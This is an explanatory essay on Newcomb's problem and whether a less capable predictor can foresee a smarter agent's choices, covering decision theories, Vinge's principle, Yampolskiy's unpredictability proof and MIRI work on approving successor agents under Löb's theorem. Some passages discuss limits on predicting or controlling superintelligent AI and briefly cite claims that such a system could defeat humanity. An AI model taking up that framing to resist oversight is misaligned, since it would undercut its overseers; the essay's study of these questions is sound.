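# Whether Predictors Can Reliably Outthink the Agents They Predict

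## Newcomb's problem and the objection from superior intelligence

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires. Before an agent makes a choice, a predictor forecasts it and sets the agent's rewards according to the forecast. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. Philosophers have mostly used it to argue about which of two principles of rational choice is correct. But the problem also depends on someone being able to foresee what a thinking agent will decide, which raises the question of whether anyone could do this for an agent cleverer than themselves.

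The agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, the predictor examined the agent and forecast which it would do. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except what the predictor forecast.

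| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, adds some conditions that most writers leave unstated. The predictor is part of the physical world and does not see the future directly. The agent has plenty of time to deliberate after the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, and may change its mind during that time. Without that time the puzzle would lose its point, because an agent still deliberating while the predictor worked could causally influence the prediction.

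The argument for one-boxing is based on how much money agents tend to leave with. If an agent takes only the opaque box, the predictor very probably foresaw this and put $1 million in it. If an agent takes both boxes, the predictor very probably foresaw that too and left the opaque box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000. Anyone who watched many agents choose would see that one-boxers usually leave with far more money than two-boxers.

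The argument for two-boxing is that the opaque box either already contains the $1 million or doesn't, and nothing the agent does now can change that. Either way, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. If the opaque box had a glass back and a friend of the agent could see inside, the friend would want the agent to take both boxes, whatever it contained.

Readers of *Scientific American* were introduced to the problem in July 1973 and sent in hundreds of pages of letters. Martin Gardner, the magazine's columnist, gave the letters to Nozick and printed his reply the next year. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* reports that, of the first 148 correspondents who tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 favoured one-boxing, 37 favoured two-boxing, and five proposed some way of cheating. The other 17 thought that the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, or that no such predictor could exist.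 One physicist argued that the predictor would have to know about every light signal due to reach the agent's eyes, and so would need information that travels faster than light. That argument is directed against perfect foresight by anyone. The objection from superior intelligence makes a weaker claim, because those who raise it can accept that somebody might predict the agent and deny only that a less capable party could.

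### The decision theories

Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it causes. The choice does not cause the opaque box to be full or empty, so the agent's probability p that the box is full is the same for both acts. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so an agent following CDT two-boxes however good the predictor is.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks an act by how good the outcome is expected to be given that the agent does it. One-boxing is evidence that the box is full, and an agent following EDT counts that evidence in favour of one-boxing. In the reply that Gardner printed, Nozick attacked this reasoning with a story about a man who may have inherited a fatal gene that also inclines people towards scholarship. The man would somewhat prefer an academic life, but he becomes a baseball player because that choice would be evidence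 that he lacks the gene. Nozick called the reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's career cannot change who his father was.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is an attempt to justify one-boxing without copying the baseball player. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) have the agent ask which output of its own decision procedure would have the best results, wherever that procedure is used. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of the agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator influences the other, but anyone who reads 7336 on one can be fairly sure the other shows the same. On their account, the agent should treat the predictor differently from the gene because a predictor with a model of the agent does something like work through the agent's reasons, while the gene does not work through the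 man's reasons for choosing a career. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a close relative in which the agent picks a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation it might observe. The article *Newcomb's Problem* gives the rule common to this family as deciding "as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm".

These theories give two senses in which a prediction can depend on a choice. The dependence is evidential when the agent considers a full box more likely given that it one-boxes. It is subjunctive when the prediction is based on the same decision procedure that produces the choice. Neither sense requires a perfect predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an imperfect model of the agent weakens the subjunctive connection without removing it.

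### How accurate the predictor must be

Write K for the sure sum in the transparent box, M for the large sum, and R for the predictor's accuracy, the probability that its forecast is right. Assume for now that R is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers, and that the agent values money in proportion to its amount. An agent following EDT then compares two expected payoffs:

One-boxing: R × M

Two-boxing: K + (1 − R) × M

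The second line contains the sure sum plus the chance that the predictor wrongly expected one-boxing and filled the box. One-boxing comes out ahead when R × M is greater than K + (1 − R) × M. Collecting the terms in R gives 2R × M > M + K, and dividing by 2M gives the threshold:

R > 1/2 + K/(2M)

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is 0.5005. If M is only ten times K, it is 0.55. A predictor who is right 90% of the time is well above both. With the standard payoffs, that accuracy makes one-boxing worth $900,000 to the EDT agent and two-boxing $101,000. At 51%, one-boxing is still worth more, at $510,000 compared with $491,000.

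The philosopher David Lewis had a version of this result that also covers unequal accuracies. As Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, put it, what must exceed the threshold is the average of two numbers: the agent's confidence that the forecast is right if it one-boxes, and its confidence that the forecast is right if it two-boxes. He remarked that .5005 is "not a very high standard of reliability". (He was no friend of one-boxing. He would have taken both boxes at any reliability whatever.)

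Lewis's average matters because a predictor's overall hit rate can mislead. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) points out that anyone could have scored better than 70% on *Scientific American*'s readers by predicting "one box" every time, since they favoured that answer by about five to two. This predictor is right about all the one-boxers and wrong about all the two-boxers, so Lewis's average is one half, which is below the threshold. EDT and common sense then both recommend taking both boxes, because the million is in the box whatever the agent does.

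Nozick thought the problem needed a far better predictor. Neal quotes him from 1969: "It is crucial that the predictor is almost certain to be correct." Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the probability of a correct forecast were only 0.6. By the EDT calculation, one-boxing at 0.6 is worth $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000, so he was guessing about people's intuitions, not deriving a consequence of the theory. His guess was probably wrong. Neal thinks many people would one-box at 0.6, and he notes that philosophers writing on the problem commonly set the accuracy at 90%. More directly, Nozick reported in his own *Scientific American* reply that many of the one-boxing readers had done the calculation and would one-box at any accuracy of at least .5005. People who write to magazines about puzzles are an unusual sample, and they weren't playing for money, but their answers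 are enough to refute the claim that everyone would take both boxes at 0.6.

Near-perfect accuracy still helps the agent believe that the predictor's published accuracy rate applies to its own case. An agent who hears that the predictor is right about 90% of people may suspect that some unusual trait puts it in the other 10%. Neal observes that this suspicion is much harder to maintain when the predictor is right 99.99% of the time.

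The payoffs matter at least as much as intuitions about accuracy. According to Slate, Nozick had come to think by the 1990s that both arguments deserve some weight, because even committed two-boxers would switch if the transparent box held $1, and nearly all one-boxers would switch if it held $900,000. By the formula, the EDT agent's threshold is barely over 0.5 in the first case and 0.95 in the second. So there is no single accuracy threshold for a Newcomb-like situation, and a predictor barely better than chance is enough when the sure gain is small relative to the amount that depends on the forecast.

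### The objection, and the case for partial predictors

The strongest form of the objection from superior intelligence is that a predictor can reliably foresee an agent's decision only by working through the same considerations as the agent and reaching the same conclusion. Any predictor that can do this is at least as capable as the agent, where capability means how well one finds actions that achieve one's goals in a given domain with given resources. More capable agents therefore have fewer potential predictors, and the most capable agent has none. So the more capable an agent is, the more rarely it will face anything like Newcomb's problem, and a very intelligent agent could regard the dispute between CDT and its rivals as mostly irrelevant to its life.

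The premise has support. Vinge's principle, that one usually cannot predict the exact actions of an agent smarter than oneself, is a general version of it. Neal argues that a predictor in Newcomb's problem can be nearly perfect only by accurately simulating the agent's thoughts, which is beyond present human technology and may remain so. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2013) considers the worry that predicting an agent's choices might take as much computing power as the agent uses to make them. He replies that this would not stop one agent from predicting another, since Alice would need only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict him. This is a good reply to the claim that prediction is impossible in principle, but it does not help when Alice has less computing power than Bob, which is the case the objection concerns.

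The most direct reply is that the predictor need not be close to perfect. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a paper on what decision procedure an advanced AI system ought to have, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call it a "common misconception" that Newcomb-like situations arise only with perfect predictors. In their example, an artificial agent faces a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who know its inner workings in detail. In this game, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The agent knows that the programmers can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate.

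In Soares and Fallenstein's version of the game, mutual cooperation pays each side 2, mutual defection pays each side 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other side gets nothing. Suppose the programmers cooperate exactly when they predict the agent will. If their predictions are 90% accurate, an agent following EDT expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting, so it cooperates. The break-even accuracy for these payoffs is 75%, which is much higher than in the standard Newcomb problem but well short of certainty.

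The example does not establish whether programmers could reach 90%, or 75%, accuracy against a system smarter than they are. Soares and Fallenstein assume the figure. But they attribute the programmers' advantage to inside knowledge of the agent rather than superior intelligence, which suggests where a weaker predictor might find an advantage. Lewis required even less of a predictor. He thought of prediction as putting a replica of the agent in a replica of its predicament, and held that even a poor replica may have some predictive power. Another person in the same position might be a good enough replica.

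### Three questions in one

The objection starts with a claim about what a predictor can work out and ends with a conclusion about what an agent should care about. Getting from one to the other involves at least three questions, which can have different answers.

To compute the choice, the predictor would have to reproduce the agent's reasoning, or something equivalent to it, and read off the result. The argument from capability is strongest against this kind of prediction. If the agent's decision depends on an insight that the predictor could never have had, the predictor cannot derive the decision by retracing the reasoning.

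The predictor's accuracy has to exceed the threshold. The standard problem has only two options, so blind guessing is right half the time, and the EDT agent's threshold is just one extra correct forecast in every two thousand. Slate imagines a psychologist who keeps track of how left-handers, Ph.D.s and Republicans tend to choose, and Neal works out a realistic predictor along such lines. Neither predictor has to follow the agent's reasoning. A predictor can also compute a great deal and still forecast badly. If an agent lets a fair coin decide, a predictor who knows everything about the agent except how the coin will land can do no better than chance.

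Even a perfectly accurate forecast should make no difference to what an agent following causal decision theory chooses, so the predictor's capability is irrelevant. For an agent following evidential decision theory, whether the forecast should matter depends on the agent's own probabilities given everything it knows, which may differ from the predictor's public record. The writer in Slate would take both boxes from a human predictor who relied on group statistics, however accurate, but would probably take only the opaque box from a genie.

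The objection regains some force if, as FDT holds, only forecasts based on an agent's own decision procedure should affect its choice. A predictor who exceeds the accuracy threshold by relying on a trait such as left-handedness may then not have put the agent in a Newcomb-like situation. To model the decision procedure instead, the predictor may need some of the capability that the objector says it lacks. How much it needs depends on how rough the model can be while still predicting whether the agent will take one box or two.

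## The argument that predicting an agent takes the agent's own ability

The claim that a predictor must be at least as capable as its target began as a remark about writing fiction. In 1966 the magazine *Analog* published Vernor Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!", whose hero, according to Wikipedia, is a surgically altered chimpanzee with human-level intelligence. Vinge never wrote the important sequel, about the first human with amplified intelligence, but he once tried something similar. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

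*Vinge law*, a wiki article on the idea, includes Vinge's own account of it. He advised authors to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to show them only as children, in disguise or senile. In an interview with the magazine Strange Horizons, he said that in hard science fiction one can often see where the author has added something to keep the background intelligible. He also thought the difficulty went beyond fiction. In his view, Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could, and people trying to foresee a world with intelligences greater than their own are closer to the dog's position. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge argued that technology was about to create such intelligences.

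Campbell's verdict doesn't apply directly to predictors. A novelist writing a genius has to invent the character's whole train of thought, with no genius to study. The predictor in Newcomb's problem can examine a real agent and only has to forecast how many boxes it will take.

Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, condensed Vinge's remarks into what he called Vinge's Law: characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. He allowed that authors can cheat a little by planting useful tools in earlier chapters, setting only puzzles that the character can solve, and declaring that a clever-sounding plan works. All three tricks depend on the author's control over the story. Someone predicting real agents mostly lacks such control, although whoever sets up Newcomb's problem does choose the question and picks one with two possible answers.

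In blog posts from October 2008, Yudkowsky moved from fictional characters to real agents and distinguished the unpredictability of intelligence from that of a random number generator. Yampolskiy (2019) quotes from these posts in *Unpredictability of AI*. The general version came later on Arbital, a website with many pages on AI alignment, some by Yudkowsky. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play.

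### The Deep Blue argument

The argument for the principle uses Deep Blue, which Arbital's *Deep Blue* describes as the chess program, built by IBM, that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Suppose you knew exactly where Deep Blue would play in any position. You could then play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the moves you predicted. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, Deep Blue's programmers therefore had to give up any ability to intuit its exact moves when they built a superhuman player. Written out in full, the argument is:

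1. The predictor can forecast, exactly and before the move is due, what the target would play in any position.
2. Anyone who can forecast a move in this way can make that move.
3. Anyone who makes the moves that the target would make plays as well as the target.
4. Anyone who plays as well as the target is as capable as the target at the game.
5. So the predictor is at least as capable as the target at the game.

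If the predictor is the weaker player, it can't forecast the target's moves in this way. Exact forecasting may even take more than the target's own ability, because a strong player still makes mistakes and a perfect forecaster would have to foresee those too. If the forecaster also recognized some of them as mistakes, it could avoid them and play better than the target.

The argument is hard to dispute for chess, but it only works because it assumes that the forecasts are exact, cover every position, and arrive in time. The objection from superior intelligence tends to reach the same conclusion without these assumptions.

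### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives the argument as a proof by contradiction. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person, and supposes that some person could accurately predict its decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, so he concludes that no person can accurately predict its decisions.

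The conclusion follows only if several other things are true, none of which Yampolskiy states in the proof:

- The person predicts all of the decisions, or nearly all, and not just some of them.
- The predictions arrive early enough for the person to act on them.
- The person makes the predictions without borrowing ability from a machine or from the superintelligence's own program.
- Making the same decisions is enough to be equally smart, however the person arrived at them.
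- The decisions belong to a domain in which the superintelligence can do better than a person.

The first of these matters most for Newcomb's problem. If assuming that a person can predict every decision leads to a contradiction, then the person must get at least one decision wrong. It doesn't follow that they get most decisions wrong, or that there is any particular decision they can't predict. The subtitle of the journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* fits the result better, since it refers to the impossibility of accurately predicting *all* actions of a smarter agent.

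Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he accepts that a weaker party may still do better than chance through statistical analysis. He thinks unpredictability limits how well such analysis can perform, especially for a superintelligence in a novel domain, but the proof doesn't give the limit. That limit would have to be barely above chance to keep the predictor below the EDT agent's threshold in the standard problem.

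Yampolskiy's other evidence has the same gap. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's quiz program Watson and the game-playing program AlphaZero did not know what their systems would decide on every turn, but they may still have been able to guess a great many of those decisions. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which shows that no general method can decide whether any given program will show a particular non-trivial behaviour. The theorem covers stupid programs as well as clever ones, so it can't support a link between prediction and relative ability.

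### How much a copier has to foresee

Someone can predict many of a player's moves without being able to play like that player. Some moves in chess are nearly forced, such as recapturing a piece or getting out of check, and a modest club player will foresee many of these in a grandmaster's game. The moves the club player misses are likely to be the ones that make the grandmaster strong.

Suppose a copier forecasts each of Deep Blue's moves with 95% accuracy and its errors are independent. Over a 40-move game, it has about a 13% chance (0.95^40) of copying every move. Even at 99% accuracy, it departs from Deep Blue's play in about a third of games, and one bad move can lose a game of chess. So a forecaster can be right 95% of the time, far above any threshold that matters for the standard Newcomb problem, and still play much worse than its target.

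Arbital uses a thought experiment to make a similar point about probabilistic forecasts. RandomBlue is an imaginary player that picks each move at random, using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves in that position. Even if your probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that Deep Blue plays the moves you rate at 5% about 5% of the time, you would still expect to beat RandomBlue. You can therefore have probabilistic knowledge of a strong player's moves without being as strong as the player, so the contradiction in the Deep Blue argument doesn't arise.

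The copier must also be able to forecast Deep Blue's moves in new positions. Anyone can repeat the moves of a recorded game, but a live opponent will soon play something that isn't in the record. A Newcomb predictor who has watched an agent face the same two boxes a hundred times doesn't need this ability, because it has already seen the situation it has to forecast.

### Working through the program by hand

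A reader commenting on the Arbital page points out that someone with enough paper could carry out all of Deep Blue's computations by hand and so predict its exact moves. The reader suggests that people can do whatever a computer can, only far more slowly, and doubts that Deep Blue is more intelligent than a person. If Deep Blue is more intelligent, the reader concludes, Vinge's principle is false for it unless time is limited.

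The best reply is to accept the limit. Capability here is relative to resources, including time. If a program needs a billion simple steps to choose a move, a person performing one step every second without sleeping would take nearly 32 years to predict that move, and a chess clock allows minutes. Within the time the game allows, the person can neither play as well as the program nor predict it, as Vinge's principle implies. The drawback of this reply is that the principle no longer covers a predictor who has much more time than the agent, or a much faster machine.

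The reader also calls AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, less efficient than a human learner because it trained on more games than a human could play in a lifetime. That may be a good reason to rate it as less intelligent in some sense, but it doesn't affect the Deep Blue argument, which concerns only how good the moves are. Needing a million games to learn instead of a thousand doesn't make a player easier to copy. Capability is the more useful notion of intelligence for prediction, and it is what AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* means by the word.

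A harder problem is that the person with the paper needn't understand chess. They could follow the instructions without knowing what a knight is, and end up with an exact prediction but no more skill at chess than before. A defender of the argument could answer that the relevant predictor is the person, the program and the paper together, and that this system does play as well as Deep Blue, if slowly. But if a borrowed model of the target counts towards the predictor's own ability, then every accurate predictor of this kind is as capable as its target by definition. We then couldn't use the claim to work out who can become an accurate predictor. Arbital avoids this by saying that the builder of a superhuman chess program can't predict its moves "without machine aid". In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor may use any equipment.

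Time alone is not always enough, however. According to *Vinge law*, the science fiction writer Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, but that superhumanly intelligent characters are very hard to write. Extra time helps an author depict a character who thinks fast, but it helps much less with one who has better thoughts. Unlike a person with a copy of Deep Blue's program, the author has no procedure that would eventually produce those thoughts.

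### Which ability, in which domain

AISafety.info applies the principle to agents who are less intelligent *in a given domain*, and only when the domain is rich, meaning too complicated for agents at the relevant level of intelligence to make perfect decisions. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich for most adults, because they can learn perfect play in a few games, and then even a superintelligent opponent can't find a better strategy. Any domain in which people keep discovering better strategies is rich.

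These boundaries can be less firm than they look. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagines a tic-tac-toe program that gets onto the internet through an improvised radio and pays a bystander to punch its human opponent. The wiki entry *rich domain* therefore ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than the abstract game of Go. A very capable agent facing Newcomb's boxes might likewise find a third option, as five of Gardner's correspondents tried to do by proposing ways to cheat. A weaker predictor could fail this way, but only if the situation leaves such an option open.

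A predictor can also fail to foresee what a less able agent will do. Yudkowsky notes that a program can surprise people while being less competent than they are, if it searches a part of the possibilities that humans handle badly. Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue, in 1996, by 4–2, but he lost a game, which is unlikely to have happened if he had foreseen all of the weaker player's moves. Equal ability doesn't guarantee prediction either. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes a result by Foster and Young that in some strategic situations perfectly rational agents cannot learn to predict each other from observed actions alone. These cases count against Yampolskiy's heuristic, in the 2019 paper, that the predictor's surprise is proportionate to the difference in intelligence.

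Forecasting an agent's choices is also a different skill from making good choices in the agent's place. The two are linked in the Deep Blue argument because a predictor who copied the moves it forecast would play chess like a champion. In Newcomb's problem, copying the agent's predicted choice only means taking the same number of boxes, which a predictor weaker than the agent could do without contradiction.

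### Recognizing a choice and finding it

A predictor may be able to recognize what an agent will choose without being able to come up with it. Many people can check the steps of a mathematical proof they could never have discovered. If the agent's superiority lies in thinking of good options, a predictor who already has the list of options does not need much of that ability.

How much a list of the agent's possible actions helps a predictor depends on the domain. In chess it helps very little, because the rules already determine the legal moves, and choosing the best one is most of what makes a player strong. In open-ended domains, the predictor usually doesn't have such a list. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* infers from Vinge's principle that if an agent performs at a superhuman level in a rich domain, people can't effectively imagine or search through its possible actions.

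A predictor might also have the correct answer on its list and reject it because it can't see why the answer would work. Yudkowsky's example is an 11th-century household that wants to cool its rooms. The household would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but it lacks the physics to see why an air conditioner would work, even if it were shown a sketch of one.

Newcomb's problem makes recognition easier in one way, because both options are given and anyone can understand what it is to take one box or two. A weaker predictor might not understand the agent's reason for preferring one option, but that matters only if the predictor relies on weighing the arguments.

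The argument still supports a narrower claim. Without extra resources, such as more time, more computing power or a copy of the agent's program, a less capable party cannot predict exactly and in time nearly everything a more capable agent does in a rich domain. This is a serious limit for anyone who wants to know every move of a superior opponent. A Newcomb predictor doesn't need to meet that standard. It has to forecast only one choice between two known options, may have prepared for as long as it likes, and can succeed even if it is often wrong.

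## Foreseeing a smarter agent's results without its moves

A novice playing a strong chess engine cannot predict most of its moves, but can be nearly certain of losing. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, uses Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, to estimate an amateur's chances against much better players. titotal's estimated chance of beating a master rated 2200 is 1 in 500, and of beating Magnus Carlsen, rated 2853, 1 in 24,000. These odds correspond to a rating of about 1100 for titotal. By the same formula, titotal would beat the engine Stockfish 14, which has an estimated rating of 3549, about once in 1.3 million games. titotal warns that the formula is crude for very large differences in skill, but even if the true chance were a thousand times greater, the amateur would still be very likely to lose.

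Even a much better forecaster would probably get at least one move wrong in a long chess game. Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure of a smarter agent's exact actions but fairly sure of their outcome. These beliefs are compatible because many different games end with the novice in checkmate.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between "hard calls" and "easy calls". Quirk quotes two of their examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. You will almost certainly not win the lottery, though nobody knows which numbers you will pick or which will come up. An ice cube will melt in hot water, though nobody can calculate where each molecule will go. Another of the book's easy calls is that Stockfish will beat you at chess. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's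 companion website, they extend the chess example to AI systems acting in the real world. They argue that the smarter such a system is, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will reach "whatever destination" it was steering toward.

Chess differs from ice cubes and lotteries, though. Ice melts because nearly every path the molecules could take ends in melted ice, and lottery players lose because nearly every ticket loses. But most sequences of legal chess moves would not beat even a novice, and the engine wins because it searches for the rare ones that would. So forecasting its win relies on knowing what it selects moves for and how well it selects them.

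### Random players and surprising moves

If a player picks legal moves at random, an observer has no such knowledge. When two random players meet, the observer doesn't know the moves, so they have almost no idea who will win.

Arbital illustrates the difference with RandomBlue, the imaginary player that draws its moves from your own probabilities for Deep Blue's. Suppose RandomBlue makes a move to which you gave a 2% probability. The move is probably bad, so you should expect to win sooner than you had thought. If Deep Blue makes the same move, you should expect to do worse than you had thought. Deep Blue chose it because it rated its chance of winning higher with that move than with any other, including the one you expected, so you most likely underrated the move.

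An observer with unlimited computing power would never be in this position, because it could work out every continuation, and its probabilities for the moves throughout the game would fix its probability for each result. Real observers know the rules of chess but not everything that follows from them. *If Anyone Builds It* explains in a footnote that a smarter player knows more truths about the possible games than you do, so when its move surprises you, that is evidence that you missed a consequence of the rules.

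The limits of predicting results from ability are easy to overlook in chess, where skill decides nearly everything and everyone knows the engine's goal. No amount of skill beats a fair roulette wheel, so you can infer little about a gambler's winnings from their intelligence. And an observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can't infer the result from its ability. Quirk agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would decide to. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves argue in their book that people will find it hard to foresee what a trained AI system prefers, just as aliens watching our distant ancestors would have struggled to foresee ice cream.

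### Approving a successor

An agent that builds a more capable successor, or rewrites its own code, has to decide whether the result will act well, even though it doesn't know what the result will do. *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report by Fallenstein and Soares for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives a smaller-scale example, in which a chess program that can model itself has to decide whether to think for another minute. It can't know what its next thoughts will be, but it wouldn't keep thinking if it expected them to be aimed at losing.

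*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) rejects evaluating a successor by working out what it would do in every situation and checking that this is acceptable, because doing so conflicts with Vinge's principle. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*, the standard framework of expected utility maximization also violates the principle. This is because classical Bayesian decision theory assumes logical omniscience, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, meaning that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent would know what any program would do as soon as it had read the code.

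A limited parent has to reason about all the actions its successor might take without listing them. Deep Blue's programmers did this informally when they concluded, from how the program searched, that its every move would be an attempt to win. In a formal version, the successor's actions appear only in general statements such as "for every action a, if the successor takes a, then a is safe".

### The proof and where it breaks

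Fallenstein and Soares modelled this general reasoning with formal proofs. They didn't expect real agents to base all their behaviour on proofs, but engineers already use formal methods for software that has to be extremely reliable, such as autopilots.

In the basic scheme, the successor takes an action only if it has a proof, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, make this precise by dividing the agent into parts. A clever but untrusted part, the suggester, proposes an action with a proof that it is safe, meaning that its expected utility is at least as high as that of a default action, such as doing nothing. Another part, the checker, checks the proof. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the default if it isn't. The checker doesn't need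 to be as clever as the suggester, because it doesn't have to find the proof.

The parent also reasons in T, and would like to approve the successor with this argument:

1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. So every action the successor takes is safe.

The parent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. The second line causes the trouble. People who trust T will accept it without hesitation, but the parent has to prove it in T, and a theorem that the mathematician M. H. Löb published in 1955 stands in the way. Löb's theorem applies to any formal system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. For any statement S:

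*If T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S.*

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only if it already proves S. Let S be the false statement 0 = 1. Then "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. So T can prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

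Now let S be "this action is safe". If the parent could prove the second line for every action, Löb's theorem would imply that T already proves every action safe, even disastrous ones. Fallenstein and Soares point out that every alternative would then be at least as good as the default, so the default would be the worst possible policy.

A parent that could list its successor's actions might avoid the difficulty by looking for a separate proof that each one was safe. It needs the general certificate because it can't list them. But the obstacle doesn't depend on the successor being smarter, since the parent can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty, now known as the Löbian obstacle, in 2013. It doesn't depend on unlimited computing power either. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded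 Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed.

### What the repairs give up

Building an agent to assume that its successor's proofs are reliable removes the Löbian obstacle, but it can also make the agent put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that it should press a certain button at some time. It can press the button now, or wait and be in exactly the same situation a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that a still later self will. The button gets pressed either way, so the agent waits. Every later self reasons the same way, and the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, without the extra assumption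 can't complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle prevents the paradox in this case, and a good repair would have to remove the obstacle without allowing the paradox.

A parent can safely approve a successor that uses a weaker system. If T₀ is ZFC and each later system adds the assumption that the previous system's proofs are reliable, an agent using T₇ can approve a successor using T₆, which can approve one using T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent reaches T₀ and can't justify further rewrites in this way. Each successor also has less mathematics to reason with than its parent.

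Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each system certifies the next, so the agent never runs out of rewrites. But the certificate covers only statements that some checkable property holds at every time, such as "The AI has not destroyed the world by time t" for every t. It does not cover a statement like "The agent will eventually press the button."

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act, or forbidding a machine to rewrite certain parts of its code. Either restriction removes some of the freedom that made a successor worth building. Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that common logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about their own reasoning, and offers two replacements.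 Any such replacement must drop or weaken an assumption from which Löb's theorem follows, such as the assumption that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it.

Replacing proofs with probabilities looks more promising. Demski notes in *Understanding Trust* that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and gives some preliminary results there. But an agent that relies on probabilities gives up certainty about its successor, and it doesn't automatically avoid the procrastination paradox. According to Fallenstein and Soares, a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues has this problem in almost the same form as proof-based systems. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats full certification of a successor as impossible and instead proposes approximate trust over a limited period.

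*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions whether proof is worth so much effort. An agent's proofs about its environment depend on prior probabilities it must assume, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they think it suits the narrower job of checking a successor's source code.

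### What a Newcomb predictor can use

The predictor in Newcomb's problem needs only a well-supported belief that the agent reasons well, not a proof. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it from having that belief.

The greater difficulty is using a belief about how well the agent reasons to predict a particular choice. Suppose someone asks an honest, superhumanly able mathematician whether a famous conjecture is true. You could be nearly certain that the answer will be correct but have no idea whether it will be "yes" or "no", because you don't know whether the conjecture is true. If you had already seen a proof of it, you could confidently predict "yes".

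If a predictor knows that all of an agent's choices share some property, it can rule out any option that it recognizes as lacking that property. Quirk lists among the book's easy calls the prediction, which a person could have made in 1975, that future chess programs would not throw away their queens. This rules out some terrible moves but usually leaves plenty of others, and a weak player may mistake a brilliant queen sacrifice for a blunder. It identifies the program's next move only when every other move really would throw the queen away.

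In Newcomb's problem, knowing the agent's goal usually doesn't tell the predictor which of the two options the agent will choose. Soares and Fallenstein observe that more resources help with nearly any goal, so the predictor can be fairly confident that the agent wants the million, even without knowing what else it wants. But one-boxers and two-boxers both want the money. The predictor also can't start by forecasting the result, as the novice does in chess, because whether the agent leaves with a million depends on whether the predictor puts it in the box.

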